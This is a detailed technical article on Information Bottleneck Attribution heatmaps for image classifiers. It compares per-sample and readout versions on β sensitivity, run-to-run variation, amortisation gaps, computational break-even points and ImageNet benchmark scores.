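The number of bits on a heatmap depends on β. Raising β from 1/k to 10/k reduces the average by a factor of about 2.5 for the same images and classifier. A score of 3 bits therefore has no fixed meaning unless β is given, and two heatmaps are comparable in bits only if they used the same β. The IBA software applies its beta parameter to the mean information per feature instead of the sum, so its default of 10 corresponds to 10/k in the paper.

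The theory doesn't determine the right β. The published value comes from a search on ImageNet classifiers, and a new type of model may need a new search. For example, *Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution* tunes β together with the layer and the noise strength on 500 ordinary image-text pairs and 500 chest X-rays with reports, all kept separate from the test data.

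Huang and colleagues try to make the choice of β matter less by varying the noise strength with how reliable each image-text pair appears to be. In their tests, this variant stayed close to its best performance for β values from 0.0001 to 0.1 and was less sensitive to β than competing methods.

*Narrowing Information Bottleneck Theory for Multimodal Image-Text Representations Interpretability* (2025) removes β. It moves a single λ for the whole layer from fully open to fully closed and credits each feature with its share of what is lost along the way. This removes the need to balance two terms or optimise a mask. For images, it measures what is lost as a change in the similarity between image and text, so the scores are no longer in bits. It also no longer searches for a small set of regions that suffices for the prediction, and the guarantee for dark regions is based on that search.

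### Choosing the class to explain

The target class appears only in L_CE. The noise, the feature statistics and L_I are the same for every class, so one can explain any class the classifier can predict by changing the target. In the usage example for IBA, the target is an index in the loss function. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, one optimisation with the target "cat" and another with "dog" produce two heatmaps and together take 200 passes. The heatmaps can show whether the classifier's evidence for "cat" comes from the part of the image that contains the cat.

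The target can also be a score instead of a class. Khakzar and colleagues explain a model that rates chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients with a total severity score from 0 to 18. If the loss is the squared difference from a low target score, the heatmap highlights the healthier regions, because they contain the information that keeps the score low. Khakzar and colleagues also try a loss that compares the model's output with the mask applied to its output for the intact X-ray. This highlights whatever is sufficient for the intact X-ray's output.

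With a classifier, the target can similarly be the true label or the predicted one. These differ on the 24% of test images that the ResNet-50 in these experiments misclassifies. Suppose it classifies a wolf as a husky. If the target is "husky", the mask keeps features that are sufficient for that prediction, such as snow in the background. If the target is "wolf", the mask is fitted to keep features that support "wolf" and replace those that count against it with noise, possibly including the snow. The "wolf" heatmap shows what evidence was available for the correct label, but a user who read it as an explanation of the classifier's decision would miss the cause of the error.

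Fitting to the true label can correct such errors. Schulz and colleagues report that after the optimisation the classifier usually gives the target a probability close to 1, which they take as a sign that the mask has removed only negative evidence, meaning features that count against the target. With masks fitted to the true label, the classifier is more accurate than it is without a mask. However, the optimisation uses the label, so this improvement is not available for new images with unknown labels.

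The method may also produce a plausible heatmap for a class that is not in the picture, because the mask can amplify weak evidence by removing whatever contradicts it. Huang and colleagues describe such forced explanations in image-text models, where existing methods may highlight parts of an image even when the caption does not match it. For a classifier, a simple precaution is to check the target class's probability without the mask. If the probability rises from 0.001 to 0.9 when the mask is applied, the heatmap explains a prediction that the classifier did not make on the original image.

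### How much the heatmap varies between runs

Two runs on the same image give slightly different heatmaps. The noise is the only source of randomness in the algorithm, because the starting mask is fixed and the formula for the final scores is deterministic. Schulz and colleagues call the variation slight but do not measure it.

They could have measured the variation between two ordinary runs directly with SSIM, a similarity index that is 1 for identical images. They already used SSIM to check that heatmaps depend on the classifier's weights, comparing the heatmaps before and after replacing weights with random values. Randomising the final layer lowered the average SSIM by around 0.4. Comparing two ordinary runs would have shown how much of that drop the noise could account for.

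Studies that repeat runs of related methods do not isolate this effect either. *SAM* (2020) runs Meaningful Perturbation, which also optimises a mask for each image, with five random seeds and compares the heatmaps by SSIM. The heatmaps are more similar for robust classifiers than for regular ones, so the variation may depend on the classifier as well as the method. But the seeds determine the starting mask, which the per-sample bottleneck always sets to the same values.

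Huang and colleagues test a method that fits an information bottleneck to each image-text pair. On photographs with matching captions, its average overlap with the correct object was 14.2%, with a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points over five seeds. This spread doesn't isolate the effect of the noise in the mask, because Grad-CAM, which has no random step, had a standard deviation of 3.3 points in the same test. The seeds must have changed something besides that noise, perhaps the selection of images or captions.

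*Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution* averages its tuning scores over three runs, so those scores don't show how much the results vary between runs. The paper also notes that heatmaps for text are usually more stable than those for images, but this comes from a discussion of how the settings affect the result, not from a measurement of repeated runs.

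The claim that the variation is slight is plausible because each heatmap draws on 100 noise samples, but it is untested. Users can test it by running the method several times on one of their own images. Five runs take 500 passes, and a region that is bright in only two of them deserves little trust. Averaging the five heatmaps or using more copies per step would reduce the variation. The narrowing method is deterministic, so it avoids the problem.

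### Discarding redundant evidence

The mask may also discard useful evidence when a photograph shows several objects of the same class, because the objective penalises the information kept as well as the classification error. Suppose a picture shows two zebras. With both visible, L_CE is 0.01 and the average information loss is 0.2 nats per feature. With only one visible, L_CE rises to 0.05 and the average information loss falls to 0.1. At β = 10/k, the total loss is 0.01 + 2 = 2.01 with both zebras and 0.05 + 1 = 1.05 with one, so the optimisation favours masking one of them. The heatmap would then make it look as if the classifier had overlooked a zebra that it can recognise.

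Lowering β can restore the second zebra to the heatmap. At 0.1/k, the total loss is 0.03 if both zebras are kept and 0.06 if only one is. But a lower β also lets through more of the background, so the heatmap becomes less selective. If the two zebras provide equally good evidence and only one is kept, the noise may determine which, and repeated runs could highlight different zebras. This variation would be much larger than the slight one that Schulz and colleagues describe. Repeating the optimisation on images with several objects would show whether it occurs.

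Khakzar and colleagues address the limitation by reversing the task. The original method looks for the smallest part of the feature map that preserves the prediction. Their Inverse IBA looks for the smallest part whose removal destroys it. It uses a reversed mixture for the classification term,

Z_inv = λε + (1 − λ)R

and minimises

L_inv = βL_I − L_CE(Z_inv)

In the reversed mixture, λ = 1 replaces a feature with noise. The minus sign rewards a high classification loss, so λ rises wherever noise harms the prediction, while L_I pushes it towards 0 everywhere else. In the zebra example, the mask has to cover both animals, because either one alone would still support the prediction, so both appear in the heatmap.

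The X-ray examples of Khakzar and colleagues show this difference. In one X-ray from the BrixIA dataset, doctors had scored the severity of COVID-19 in six lung regions. The original method highlighted two regions scored 3 as sufficient for the classifier to detect that score. Inverse IBA highlighted all the regions scored 3, but also one scored 1. The example doesn't show whether the classifier used the milder region or the method marked too much.

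The measurements are also mixed. In the deletion test, which removes the highest-scored pixels first, the classifier's output fell further with Inverse IBA than with the original method. On BrixIA, Inverse IBA also overlapped better with the scored regions at all three severity levels, for example 0.245 against 0.130 for a severity score of 2. On NIH ChestX-ray8, however, its average overlap with the experts' boxes was lower, at 0.088 against 0.114. This does not necessarily mean its attributions were worse, because a classifier may use different evidence than doctors do.

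The deletion result is more relevant to the claim that Inverse IBA finds all the evidence, but the test favours a method optimised for deletion. Schulz and colleagues also warn that removing image tiles can disrupt a network even when the tiles contain no meaningful information, because networks are sensitive to subtle changes in their input. A mask optimised to destroy the prediction could exploit the same sensitivity. Inverse IBA is therefore useful for finding a second zebra that the original method dropped, but a region that appears only in its heatmap needs a separate check, such as testing whether the classifier can recognise the class from that region alone.

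## The readout bottleneck: training a network to predict the mask

The per-sample bottleneck starts from the same open mask for every image, so the thousandth photograph of a dog takes as much computation as the first. The readout bottleneck moves this work into the training of a second network, the readout network. Schulz and colleagues train it on the ImageNet training set.

### Two forward passes

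In training, every image goes through the classifier twice:

1. In the clean pass, the classifier processes the image without noise. The method records feature maps from several depths, along with the final class scores.
2. The readout network computes a mask from these recordings, with one λ for each feature in the bottleneck layer.
3. In the noisy pass, the classifier processes the image again with the bottleneck in place, so the later layers receive Z instead of R. Their output determines L_CE, while the mask and the features determine L_I.
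4. The gradient of the total loss runs back through the later layers to the mask and on into the readout network. Only the readout network's weights change, because the classifier is frozen.

The clean pass has to come first because the right mask for an early layer depends on what the later layers compute. An early feature may respond to a curved edge that could belong to a dog's ear or a cushion. The deeper feature maps and the class scores contain the information needed to tell which, and they exist only after the image has passed through the whole classifier.

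Computing a heatmap for a new image takes only the clean pass and the readout network. The KL formula gives the bits in each feature from λ and the feature's value, without any noise or gradients, so the readout bottleneck produces the same heatmap for an image every time, unlike the per-sample bottleneck. The noisy pass is still useful for checking whether the prediction holds when the mask is applied.

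### The readout network

Schulz and colleagues credit the readout concept to Kümmerer, Theis and Bethge, who introduced it in 2014 to predict where people look in a picture. A readout collects feature maps from different depths of a trained network and combines them with 1×1 convolutions. A 1×1 convolution is a filter that computes a weighted sum of all the channels at each position, using the same weights throughout.

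The recorded maps must have the same grid before a 1×1 convolution can combine them, so the method enlarges the deeper ones by bilinear interpolation. For ResNet-50 and an image of 224 × 224 pixels, the readout network receives the following:

| Recorded output | Channels | Original grid |
|---|---|---|
| conv2_3 (the bottleneck layer) | 256 | 56 × 56 |
| conv3_4 | 512 | 28 × 28 |
| conv4_6 | 1,024 | 14 × 14 |
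| conv5_3 | 2,048 | 7 × 7 |
| Final class scores | 1,000 | 1 × 1 |

The readout network takes in 4,840 numbers at each position of the 56 × 56 grid and returns 256 values of λ. It applies three 1×1 convolutions, with a ReLU (which replaces negative values with zero) between them and a sigmoid at the end. The same Gaussian blur as in the per-sample version then smooths the mask. In VGG-16, the bottleneck follows conv3_1, and the readout network also takes in the outputs of conv4_1, conv5_1 and conv5_3 and the class scores.

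None of the three convolutions compares neighbouring positions, but Schulz and colleagues point out that the network still has a large field of view, because a deep feature already summarises a wide area of the image. One value from conv5_3 covers 8 × 8 positions of the mask, so the deep maps can show roughly where the object is, and conv2_3 can supply the finer detail.

The readout network has no input for a target class, so it returns one mask per image, while the per-sample bottleneck can fit one for each class. Not all trained explainers have this limitation. The explainer in *Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) also takes the target class as input, encoded as a learned vector of 1,024 numbers, so it can produce a different heatmap for each class. A readout network could presumably take the same kind of input.

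### Training and tuning

Schulz and colleagues train the readout network with Adam, a learning rate of 0.00001, batches of 16 images and β = 10/k. The bottleneck layer has 256 channels of 56 × 56 positions in both classifiers, so k, the number of features, is 802,816, twice as many as in the per-sample version. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, so one epoch, a full pass through them, takes about 80,000 steps. The number of epochs is 20 in the paper's text but 10 in its table of settings, so training takes about 1.6 million or 800,000 steps.

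Readout training uses a learning rate 100,000 times lower than the per-sample bottleneck. The per-sample bottleneck fits one image's mask in only ten steps, so each step must be large. In readout training, each step changes weights that determine the masks of all images, so a large step that improves the masks for the current batch of 16 could make the others worse.

Tuning the readout bottleneck is much harder because each trial requires training a network. Schulz and colleagues searched three learning rates and four values of β, or 12 combinations. The values they list for the per-sample bottleneck allow 3,024 combinations, which also vary the blur width and number of steps. They chose both versions' settings by degradation score, so some of the per-sample version's advantage on that score may come from finer tuning.

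### Amortisation and its gap

Training one network to output the solutions of many optimisation problems is called amortisation. *Training Variational Autoencoders with Buffered Stochastic Variational Inference* (2019) describes it as learning to map each sample directly to its optimal parameters. For the readout bottleneck, the samples are images and the parameters are the mask values.

A predicted mask will rarely be the best one for its image. Let L(λ; x) be the loss of mask λ on image x, averaged over the noise, let λ*(x) be the mask with the lowest loss, and let g(x) be the mask that the trained network predicts. The amortisation gap for the image is then

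gap(x) = L(g(x); x) − L(λ*(x); x)

The gap is never negative, because no mask can have a lower loss than λ*(x). Averaged over new images, it splits into two parts. Let g_best be the network with the lowest average loss that the chosen architecture allows:

average gap = [ L(g_best) − L(λ*) ] + [ L(g) − L(g_best) ]

The bracketed term containing λ* is the capacity gap. It would remain even with unlimited data and perfect training, because the architecture can't represent the full mapping from images to masks. The bracketed term containing g is the training gap, which arises when the optimisation stops before reaching the optimum or when the network fits its training images better than new ones.

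The idea of an amortisation gap comes from research on variational autoencoders, which learn to generate data such as images from short codes. An encoder network predicts a distribution over codes for each image. In *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018) measured the gap by discarding the encoder's prediction and optimising the distribution for each training image separately. The encoder's predictions were worse by 1.34 nats on MNIST digits, 4.22 on Fashion-MNIST clothing pictures, and 37.47 on a simplified version of CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, though the CIFAR figure is based on only 100 images. On the two harder datasets, the gap was larger than the error from restricting the distributions to simple Gaussians.

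Their other experiments relate to both parts of the gap. Increasing each hidden layer of the encoder from 200 to 500 units reduced the gap from 1.34 to 1.11 nats on MNIST and from 4.22 to 3.09 on Fashion-MNIST. On a separate MNIST model, an encoder with no hidden layers left a gap of 43.22 nats. Capacity matters, but the larger encoder also overfitted and predicted less well on held-out Fashion-MNIST images. *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) describes the same trade-off and argues for deliberately limiting the encoder's capacity to protect against overfitting.

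It is hard to say whether overfitting or limited network capacity contributes more to the gap between the readout bottleneck's masks and the best per-sample masks. The large training set should limit overfitting, but ImageNet photographs vary far more than handwritten digits, so three 1×1 convolutions may not capture the best mask for each of them. The best per-sample mask also depends on the target label, which the readout network does not receive, so some of the gap would remain with any architecture that reads only the classifier's outputs.

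A mask with a higher loss can still give a better heatmap. In the earlier example of two zebras, the best mask hides one of them, which lowers the loss from 2.01 to 1.05. The readout network applies the same weights at every position, so if the two zebras produce the same features, it must give them the same λ and can't hide only one. If it keeps both, it has an amortisation gap of 0.96 but arguably the better heatmap. Schulz and colleagues mention discarding redundant evidence as a weakness of only the per-sample bottleneck, which fits this reasoning, but they do not test the two versions on such images.

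The published comparisons of the two versions do not measure the amortisation gap either. The readout bottleneck sits in an earlier layer than the per-sample bottleneck, so the two solve different problems. The per-sample mask also only approximates λ*, because the optimisation stops after ten steps. Cremer and colleagues checked progress every 100 steps and stopped only when ten checks in a row brought no improvement. To measure the gap cleanly, one would place both bottlenecks in the same layer with the same β, run the per-sample optimisation until the loss stopped falling, and compare the two losses on held-out images.

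### Other trained explainers

Many trained explainers are trained to reproduce the results of a slower method, often Shapley values. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the model's output when the feature is added to a set of others. Calculating it exactly for d features takes 2^d runs of the model, so 20 features need about a million (*Selective Explanations*, Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon, 2024). FastSHAP (2022) is a well-known network that estimates these values in a single pass. *GRAIL* (2026) applies the same approach to time series. Its exact calculation takes 17.9 seconds for one heartbeat in an electrocardiogram, and a trained explainer is about a thousand times faster.

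The targets can be approximate. Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe training a network on noisy estimates of Shapley values that take little compute, since the network can average out the noise over many examples. But Schinagl and colleagues warn that an explainer that learns from another method may also reproduce its biases.

The readout bottleneck is trained on the classifier's response to masked features, not on per-sample masks. The quality of per-sample masks therefore doesn't limit it, which matters because ten steps may not find the best ones.

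L2X (2018), another explainer without a teacher, selects a fixed number of features for each input. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) reports that this number ranged from 4 to 10 in the original experiments and that the selection procedure requires too much computation when the number is large. Schinagl and colleagues object that L2X assumes a small, separable set of features carries the evidence, which may not hold for complex vision models. The readout bottleneck makes a weaker assumption because it penalises each bit of information instead of limiting the number of features. It can therefore keep a little information from many features when the evidence is spread out.

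### Whether trained explainers match optimisation for each input

Møller and colleagues compare a trained explainer, Ra-NEM, directly with the per-sample bottleneck. Like the readout network, Ra-NEM reads intermediate features of the frozen classifier, but it ranks the pixels of the image instead of masking a feature map. In training, it keeps the highest-ranked pixels, replaces the rest with zeros, noise or a blurred version of the image, and learns to keep the probability of the predicted class high. It does this for six different numbers of kept pixels per image.

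The comparison uses 1,000 ImageNet photographs and scores faithfulness as the area under an insertion curve minus the area under a deletion curve. The insertion curve tracks the classifier's confidence as pixels are restored to a blurred image, most important first. The deletion curve tracks it as pixels are removed in the same order.

| Classifier | Per-sample bottleneck | Ra-NEM |
|---|---|---|
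| ResNet-50 | 0.531 | 0.607 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.311 | 0.468 |
| VGG-16 | 0.522 | 0.395 |

The trained explainer wins on ResNet-50 and on ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, but clearly loses on VGG-16. Møller and colleagues suspect that the explainer sometimes highlights the wrong area because it predicts the mask without checking it against the classifier's output for that image. One would expect this weakness from amortisation.

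The two wins are less informative than they look, because Ra-NEM trains on the same kind of curve that produces the score, while the per-sample bottleneck minimises a different loss. An older explainer, NEMt, has the same architecture and number of trainable weights as Ra-NEM, but it learns to find a small sufficient set of pixels. On ResNet-50 it scores 0.505, below the per-sample bottleneck. Changing the training objective was thus enough to raise a trained explainer's score above that of the per-sample bottleneck.

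Randomness in training has a smaller effect. Five further training runs of Ra-NEM on ResNet-50 scored between 0.581 and 0.602, all below the headline figure of 0.607 but well above 0.531. A trained network always produces the same heatmap for a given image, but training it again produces somewhat different heatmaps.

Schinagl and colleagues compare two methods that pursue the same goal. Their explainer, AHA, is trained on smooth approximations of the insertion and deletion curves, while MDA optimises the two curves afresh for each image. On a vision transformer, AHA scores higher than MDA on the difference between the curves (0.473 against 0.456) and takes 0.016 seconds per image instead of 13.6. But AHA ranks pixels while MDA ranks whole patches, and Schinagl and colleagues attribute AHA's strength to its finer resolution. TIS, which tests subsets of patches for each image, scores higher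 than both at 0.496.

Trained explainers can therefore compete with methods that work on each input separately, at least when they are trained on the measure used to score them. None of these results isolates how much amortisation reduces attribution quality, which would require comparing the two approaches with the same objective, resolution and layer. The readout bottleneck also remains untested in these results, because Møller and colleagues followed the recommendation in the literature and included only the per-sample version.

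### Costs and the break-even point

A per-sample heatmap takes 100 forward and 100 backward passes. Training the readout network takes two forward passes and one backward pass per image in each epoch, which adds up to 25.6 million forward and 12.8 million backward passes for 1.28 million images and 10 epochs.

The break-even point depends on how long a backward pass takes. In ordinary training, it takes about twice as long as a forward pass because it computes gradients for the weights as well as the features. Here the classifier's weights are frozen, so the ratio is probably closer to one. The table gives all computation in units of forward passes.

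| | Backward pass costs 1 | Backward pass costs 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Training per image | 3 | 4 |
| Training for 10 epochs | 38.4 million | 51.2 million |
| One per-sample heatmap | 200 | 300 |
| Break-even, 10 epochs | 192,000 heatmaps | 171,000 heatmaps |
| Break-even, 20 epochs | 384,000 heatmaps | 341,000 heatmaps |

The per-sample bottleneck therefore takes less computation for fewer than about 170,000 heatmaps, which includes explaining all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set. The amounts of computation are modest in absolute terms. Møller and colleagues measured 0.117 seconds for a per-sample heatmap of ResNet-50 on one RTX 4090 graphics card, so 192,000 heatmaps would take a little over six hours and the validation set about an hour and a half.

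The calculation leaves out the readout network's computation, which may be considerable. With 4,840 inputs at each of 3,136 positions, each output channel of its first convolution takes about 15 million multiplications. If that convolution had 256 output channels, it would need 3.9 billion, about as many as a full pass through ResNet-50. Counting these would raise the break-even point further.

Tuning adds more computation. Training all 12 combinations in the readout search for 10 epochs would take as much computation as producing two million heatmaps or more. The per-sample version also takes computation to tune, since trying all 3,024 combinations on 100 images each would require about 300,000 heatmaps. But one can tune it roughly on a few images in minutes, while a shortened readout training may not show how good the finished network would be.

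Most of the training cost comes from the size of the dataset, and other trained explainers manage with much less. Møller and colleagues trained Ra-NEM for 10 epochs on just 10,000 images. Dividing the training time by the time saved per heatmap gives much lower break-even points against the per-sample bottleneck:

| Classifier | Training (seconds) | Per-sample heatmap (seconds) | Ra-NEM heatmap (seconds) | Break-even |
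|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 700 | 0.117 | 0.003 | 6,100 heatmaps |
| ConvNeXt | 869 | 0.486 | 0.005 | 1,800 heatmaps |
| VGG-16 | 980 | 0.358 | 0.002 | 2,800 heatmaps |

A shorter training run that used one number of pixels per image instead of six took 252 seconds for ResNet-50 and reached a faithfulness of 0.520, just below the per-sample bottleneck. It would break even after about 2,200 heatmaps. Counting passes as before, a readout network trained on 10,000 images for 10 epochs would break even after roughly 1,300 to 1,500 heatmaps. It is unclear whether its masks would be good, because it would have far fewer examples from which to learn 802,816 mask values per image.

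Schinagl and colleagues give break-even points for AHA of about 1,200 heatmaps against MDA, 14,000 against TIS and 19,000 against ViT-CX, another method that perturbs patches. These figures somewhat favor AHA because they divide 4.5 hours of training by the time saved per heatmap, even though the training ran on four graphics cards and the heatmaps on one. Adding up the time on every card makes the break-even points about four times higher, though the cards were of different types.

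The break-even point doesn't matter when speed per image is more important than total computation. At 0.117 seconds per image, the per-sample bottleneck can explain about eight images per second, too few for live video at 25 frames per second. A trained explainer is then worth training even if it never produces enough heatmaps to save as much computation as its training took.

### What happens when the classifier changes

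The calculation also assumes that the classifier stays the same. A new version of the classifier, a different bottleneck layer or another value of β requires a new readout network, and each training run adds 170,000 to 190,000 heatmaps to the break-even point. A hospital that updates its classifier every month would have to explain that many images a month before the readout bottleneck took less computation than fitting a mask per image.

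The per-sample bottleneck needs only new means and variances when the classifier or layer changes. Estimating them from 10,000 images takes 10,000 forward passes, as much computation as producing 33 to 50 heatmaps. Changing β requires no preparation for the per-sample version, but each readout bottleneck is trained for a fixed β, so trying three values means training three networks. Schulz and colleagues recommend the per-sample version for two reasons, this flexibility and its better performance.

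Schinagl and colleagues list the need for a representative training set as a limitation of their own explainer, since a proprietary model's training data may be unavailable. The per-sample bottleneck also needs images, but only to estimate its means and variances.

Schinagl and colleagues show that an explainer can mislead if the network is fine-tuned after the explainer is trained. They trained AHA on an ordinary vision transformer and then fine-tuned the transformer with a small white circle in every training photograph of sunglasses. The transformer learned the shortcut, and its accuracy on sunglasses with the circle rose to 100%. The old explainer still highlighted the usual features of sunglasses, so anyone relying on its heatmaps would have missed the shortcut.

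A readout network that has not been retrained after the classifier changes might behave differently from AHA. AHA reads the image through a separate frozen network, so a change in the classifier cannot affect its first prediction. A readout network reads the classifier's own feature maps, which change with the classifier, but its weights fit the old meaning of each channel and may not suit the new one. Schulz and colleagues met this problem in their test with randomised weights, where they did not retrain the readout network, and they warn that its results there have limited value.

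### Refining a predicted mask

One could combine the two versions by having the readout network predict a mask, then improving it with a few steps of optimisation on the image. This approach is established for variational autoencoders. *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018) describes iteratively refining a network's prediction to reduce the amortisation gap. Cremer and colleagues cite earlier work in which such a hybrid improved training on sparse, high-dimensional data.

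Schinagl and colleagues tested refining heatmaps by fine-tuning AHA's weights on the test image for a few steps, with the same objective as in training. Three steps raised the difference between the insertion and deletion curves from 0.473 to 0.527, which is better than TIS, and further steps added little. The improvement is direct evidence of an amortisation gap, since the predicted heatmap was evidently not the best one under the explainer's training objective. Refinement also helped with the altered sunglasses classifier, where the heatmap moved towards the white circle over five steps.

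However, three steps increase the time per heatmap from 0.016 to 0.547 seconds and raise the break-even point against TIS from about 14,000 to 26,000 heatmaps.

Neither Schulz and colleagues nor Schinagl and colleagues test refinement on information bottleneck attribution, but it would be easy to set up. If both bottlenecks are in the same layer, the readout network's output before its final sigmoid could replace the usual starting value of α = 5. Three steps with ten noisy copies each would take 30 noisy passes instead of 100. With the readout network's training included, this hybrid would break even with the per-sample bottleneck after about 245,000 to 276,000 heatmaps.

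The published per-sample settings would probably not suit this refinement. At a learning rate of 1, three steps can move α by about 3, enough to take λ from 0.82 to 0.18 and erase much of the prediction. A lower rate would preserve more of it. Refinement may also fail to reopen a region that the readout network has wrongly closed, for the same reason that the per-sample optimisation does not start from pure noise. Starting from a mask slightly more open than predicted might help.

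Monteiro Paes and colleagues use a slower explanation method only for inputs where the trained explainer's prediction is likely to be poor, and take a weighted average of the two explanations. They estimate the prediction's reliability either by training several explainers with different random seeds and measuring how much they disagree, or by training another network to predict the error. In one example, a language model classifies a lukewarm restaurant review as negative. The trained explainer wrongly highlights "Better than" instead of "not amazing". The combined explanation highlights the correct phrase and reduces the mean squared error from 0.31 to 0.07.

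Training the readout network takes more compute than any other part of the method, and training several to measure their disagreement would multiply that. Checking the classifier's prediction in the noisy pass takes less compute. If the prediction fails under the predicted mask, the mask has removed necessary evidence, and the per-sample bottleneck can be used for that image instead. If this happened for one image in ten, a heatmap would take 12 passes on average, made up of one clean pass, one noisy pass and a tenth of the 100 passes the per-sample bottleneck needs. The check would miss masks that let too much of the background through, because they leave the prediction intact.

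## Heatmap quality of the two versions on ImageNet classifiers

Schulz and colleagues recommend the per-sample bottleneck partly because it performs better. Their evidence comes from four tests in the 2020 paper, all on VGG-16 and ResNet-50. Two of these tests, image degradation and bounding boxes, score each version.

### Removing tiles and locating objects

The degradation test ranks image tiles by the sum of the heatmap's scores inside each one. It then removes the tiles in two runs, one starting with the least relevant and the other with the most relevant, and plots the target class's probability for each run. The degradation score is the area between the two curves.

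To make classifiers comparable, Schulz and colleagues rescale each probability p to

s = (p − b)/(t − b)

where t is the average probability for intact images and b the average for fully degraded ones. If t is 0.7 and b is 0.1, a probability of 0.4 becomes 0.5. A random ranking scores 0, because the two runs then give the same curve on average.

Heatmaps score well on the run that starts with the least relevant tiles if they identify enough evidence for the prediction. Both versions of the bottleneck optimise for almost the same thing, so the test probably suits them better than gradient-based methods. Schulz and colleagues ran the test on the full ImageNet validation set with tiles of 8 × 8 and 14 × 14 pixels (784 and 256 tiles per image).

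The bounding-box test measures how well a heatmap locates the labelled object. If the object's box contains 5,000 pixels, and 3,000 of the heatmap's 5,000 highest-scored pixels lie inside it, the score is 0.6. Schulz and colleagues used the 11,849 validation images whose boxes cover less than 33% of the picture. Random heatmaps score 0.167 on these images, so the average box covers about a sixth of the picture.

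They also considered measuring the share of the total attribution that falls inside the box, but a few pixels with extreme scores can dominate that total. Under this measure, a plain map of gradients scored best for ResNet-50.

### The scores

Schulz and colleagues compared both versions with older methods. Grad-CAM weights the channels of the last convolutional layer by their gradients for the target class, which gives a coarse heatmap. Guided Grad-CAM combines this heatmap with a finer gradient map. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the classifier's output back through the network layer by layer. The table shows the LRP variant that did best on bounding boxes. LRP has no scores for ResNet-50 because the implementation did not support that network's skip connections.

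| Method | ResNet-50, 8 × 8 tiles | ResNet-50, 14 × 14 tiles | VGG-16, 8 × 8 tiles | VGG-16, 14 × 14 tiles | ResNet-50, boxes | VGG-16, boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-sample, β = 10/k | 0.572 | 0.571 | 0.582 | 0.585 | 0.620 | 0.593 |
| Per-sample, β = 100/k | 0.534 | 0.535 | 0.542 | 0.545 | 0.574 | 0.568 |
| Readout, β = 10/k | 0.536 | 0.536 | 0.490 | 0.536 | 0.484 | 0.437 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.565 | 0.577 | 0.555 | 0.576 | 0.468 | 0.419 |
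| Grad-CAM | 0.536 | 0.541 | 0.510 | 0.517 | 0.465 | 0.399 |
| LRP | – | – | 0.462 | 0.467 | – | 0.441 |
| Random | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.167 | 0.167 |

At β = 10/k, the per-sample bottleneck beats the readout bottleneck in all six columns, by 0.035 to 0.092 on degradation and by 0.136 and 0.156 on boxes. It also beats every older method in five of the columns. In the sixth, ResNet-50 with 14 × 14 tiles, Guided Grad-CAM is slightly ahead.

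The readout bottleneck beats every older method in only one of the six columns, boxes for ResNet-50. Guided Grad-CAM beats it in all four degradation columns, and LRP narrowly beats it on boxes for VGG-16. Plain Grad-CAM, which needs no training, matches or beats it on degradation for ResNet-50. The claim in the 2020 paper's abstract that "our methods" outperform all baselines in five out of six settings is true only of the per-sample version.

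Tile size affects the readout bottleneck's score more than the per-sample version's. On VGG-16, the readout score rises from 0.490 with small tiles to 0.536 with large ones, the biggest change for any method tested on that network, and the per-sample version's lead shrinks from 0.092 to 0.049. This may be because the readout heatmaps concentrate slightly more on object edges, as Schulz and colleagues observe. A larger tile is more likely to contain both the edge and some of the interior, so it matters less which of the two the heatmap highlights.

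### Sensitivity-n

Sensitivity-n tests whether the heatmap's scores for a set of pixels add up to the effect of removing those pixels. It sets n random pixels to zero and compares the sum of their scores with the drop in the classifier's logit for the class (its raw output before conversion to a probability). It repeats this with 100 random sets and computes the correlation between the sums and the drops. Schulz and colleagues averaged the result over 1,000 validation images and varied n from a single pixel to 80% of the image.

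Removing individual pixels gave every method a score below about 0.1, too low to tell the methods apart. Removing tiles of 8 × 8 pixels raised the scores to about 0.3. With tiles, the per-sample bottleneck at β = 10/k did best for both classifiers once n exceeded about 2,000 pixels, which is 4% of a 224 × 224 image, although the paper gives 2%. For small n, a method that blanks out one 8 × 8 tile at a time did best, because its scores are by definition the drops that the test measures.

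This is weaker support than the box scores. Schulz and colleagues plot the results as curves and do not state the size of the gap between the two versions. A correlation of 0.3 also means a heatmap's scores explain only about 9% of the variation in the drops.

Sensitivity-n does not suit either version particularly well. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026), which still uses the test on 1,000 ImageNet images, describes it as comparing signed sums of attribution with signed changes in the logit. Both versions measure attribution in bits, which are never negative here, so neither can mark a region as evidence against the class. Removing such a region raises the logit, while any bits assigned to it predict a drop. This should lower both versions' Sensitivity-n results without favouring one.

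### Randomising the classifier's weights

The fourth test checks whether a heatmap depends on what the classifier has learned. Starting from the last layer, it replaces the weights of more and more layers with random values and compares each new heatmap with the original by SSIM. If the heatmap hardly changes, it cannot be explaining the trained classifier. When Schulz and colleagues ran the test on 200 images, heatmaps from LRP and guided backpropagation stayed similar even when much of the network was random. Randomizing the final layer alone lowered SSIM by around 0.4 for both bottleneck versions and by more for SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients.

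The randomisation test is a fair test of the per-sample bottleneck, which fits a new mask to each randomised classifier. Schulz and colleagues did not retrain the readout network, so its curve is hard to interpret. On ResNet-50, randomising the final layer changes only the 1,000 class scores among the 4,840 numbers that the readout network receives at each position. If the heatmap then stayed similar, that might only mean that the network relies little on those scores, and if it changed, the unfamiliar input could be the cause. A fair test would retrain the readout network after each stage of randomisation.

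The per-sample version did less well in a later variant of the randomisation test, which Møller and colleagues ran on 100 images. They measured the rank correlation between the heatmaps before and after randomisation, which should ideally be close to zero. The per-sample bottleneck came close on ResNet-50, at −0.068, but reached −0.296 on ConvNeXt and −0.301 on VGG-16. Its average of −0.222 was further from zero than the average of any of the other eight methods. A negative correlation means that regions that ranked high in the original heatmap tend to rank low afterwards, so some of the original pattern survives in reverse. Schulz and colleagues saw LRP heatmaps flip in the same way and counted a flipped heatmap as similar to the original. By that standard, the per-sample bottleneck does not fully pass on VGG-16 or ConvNeXt.

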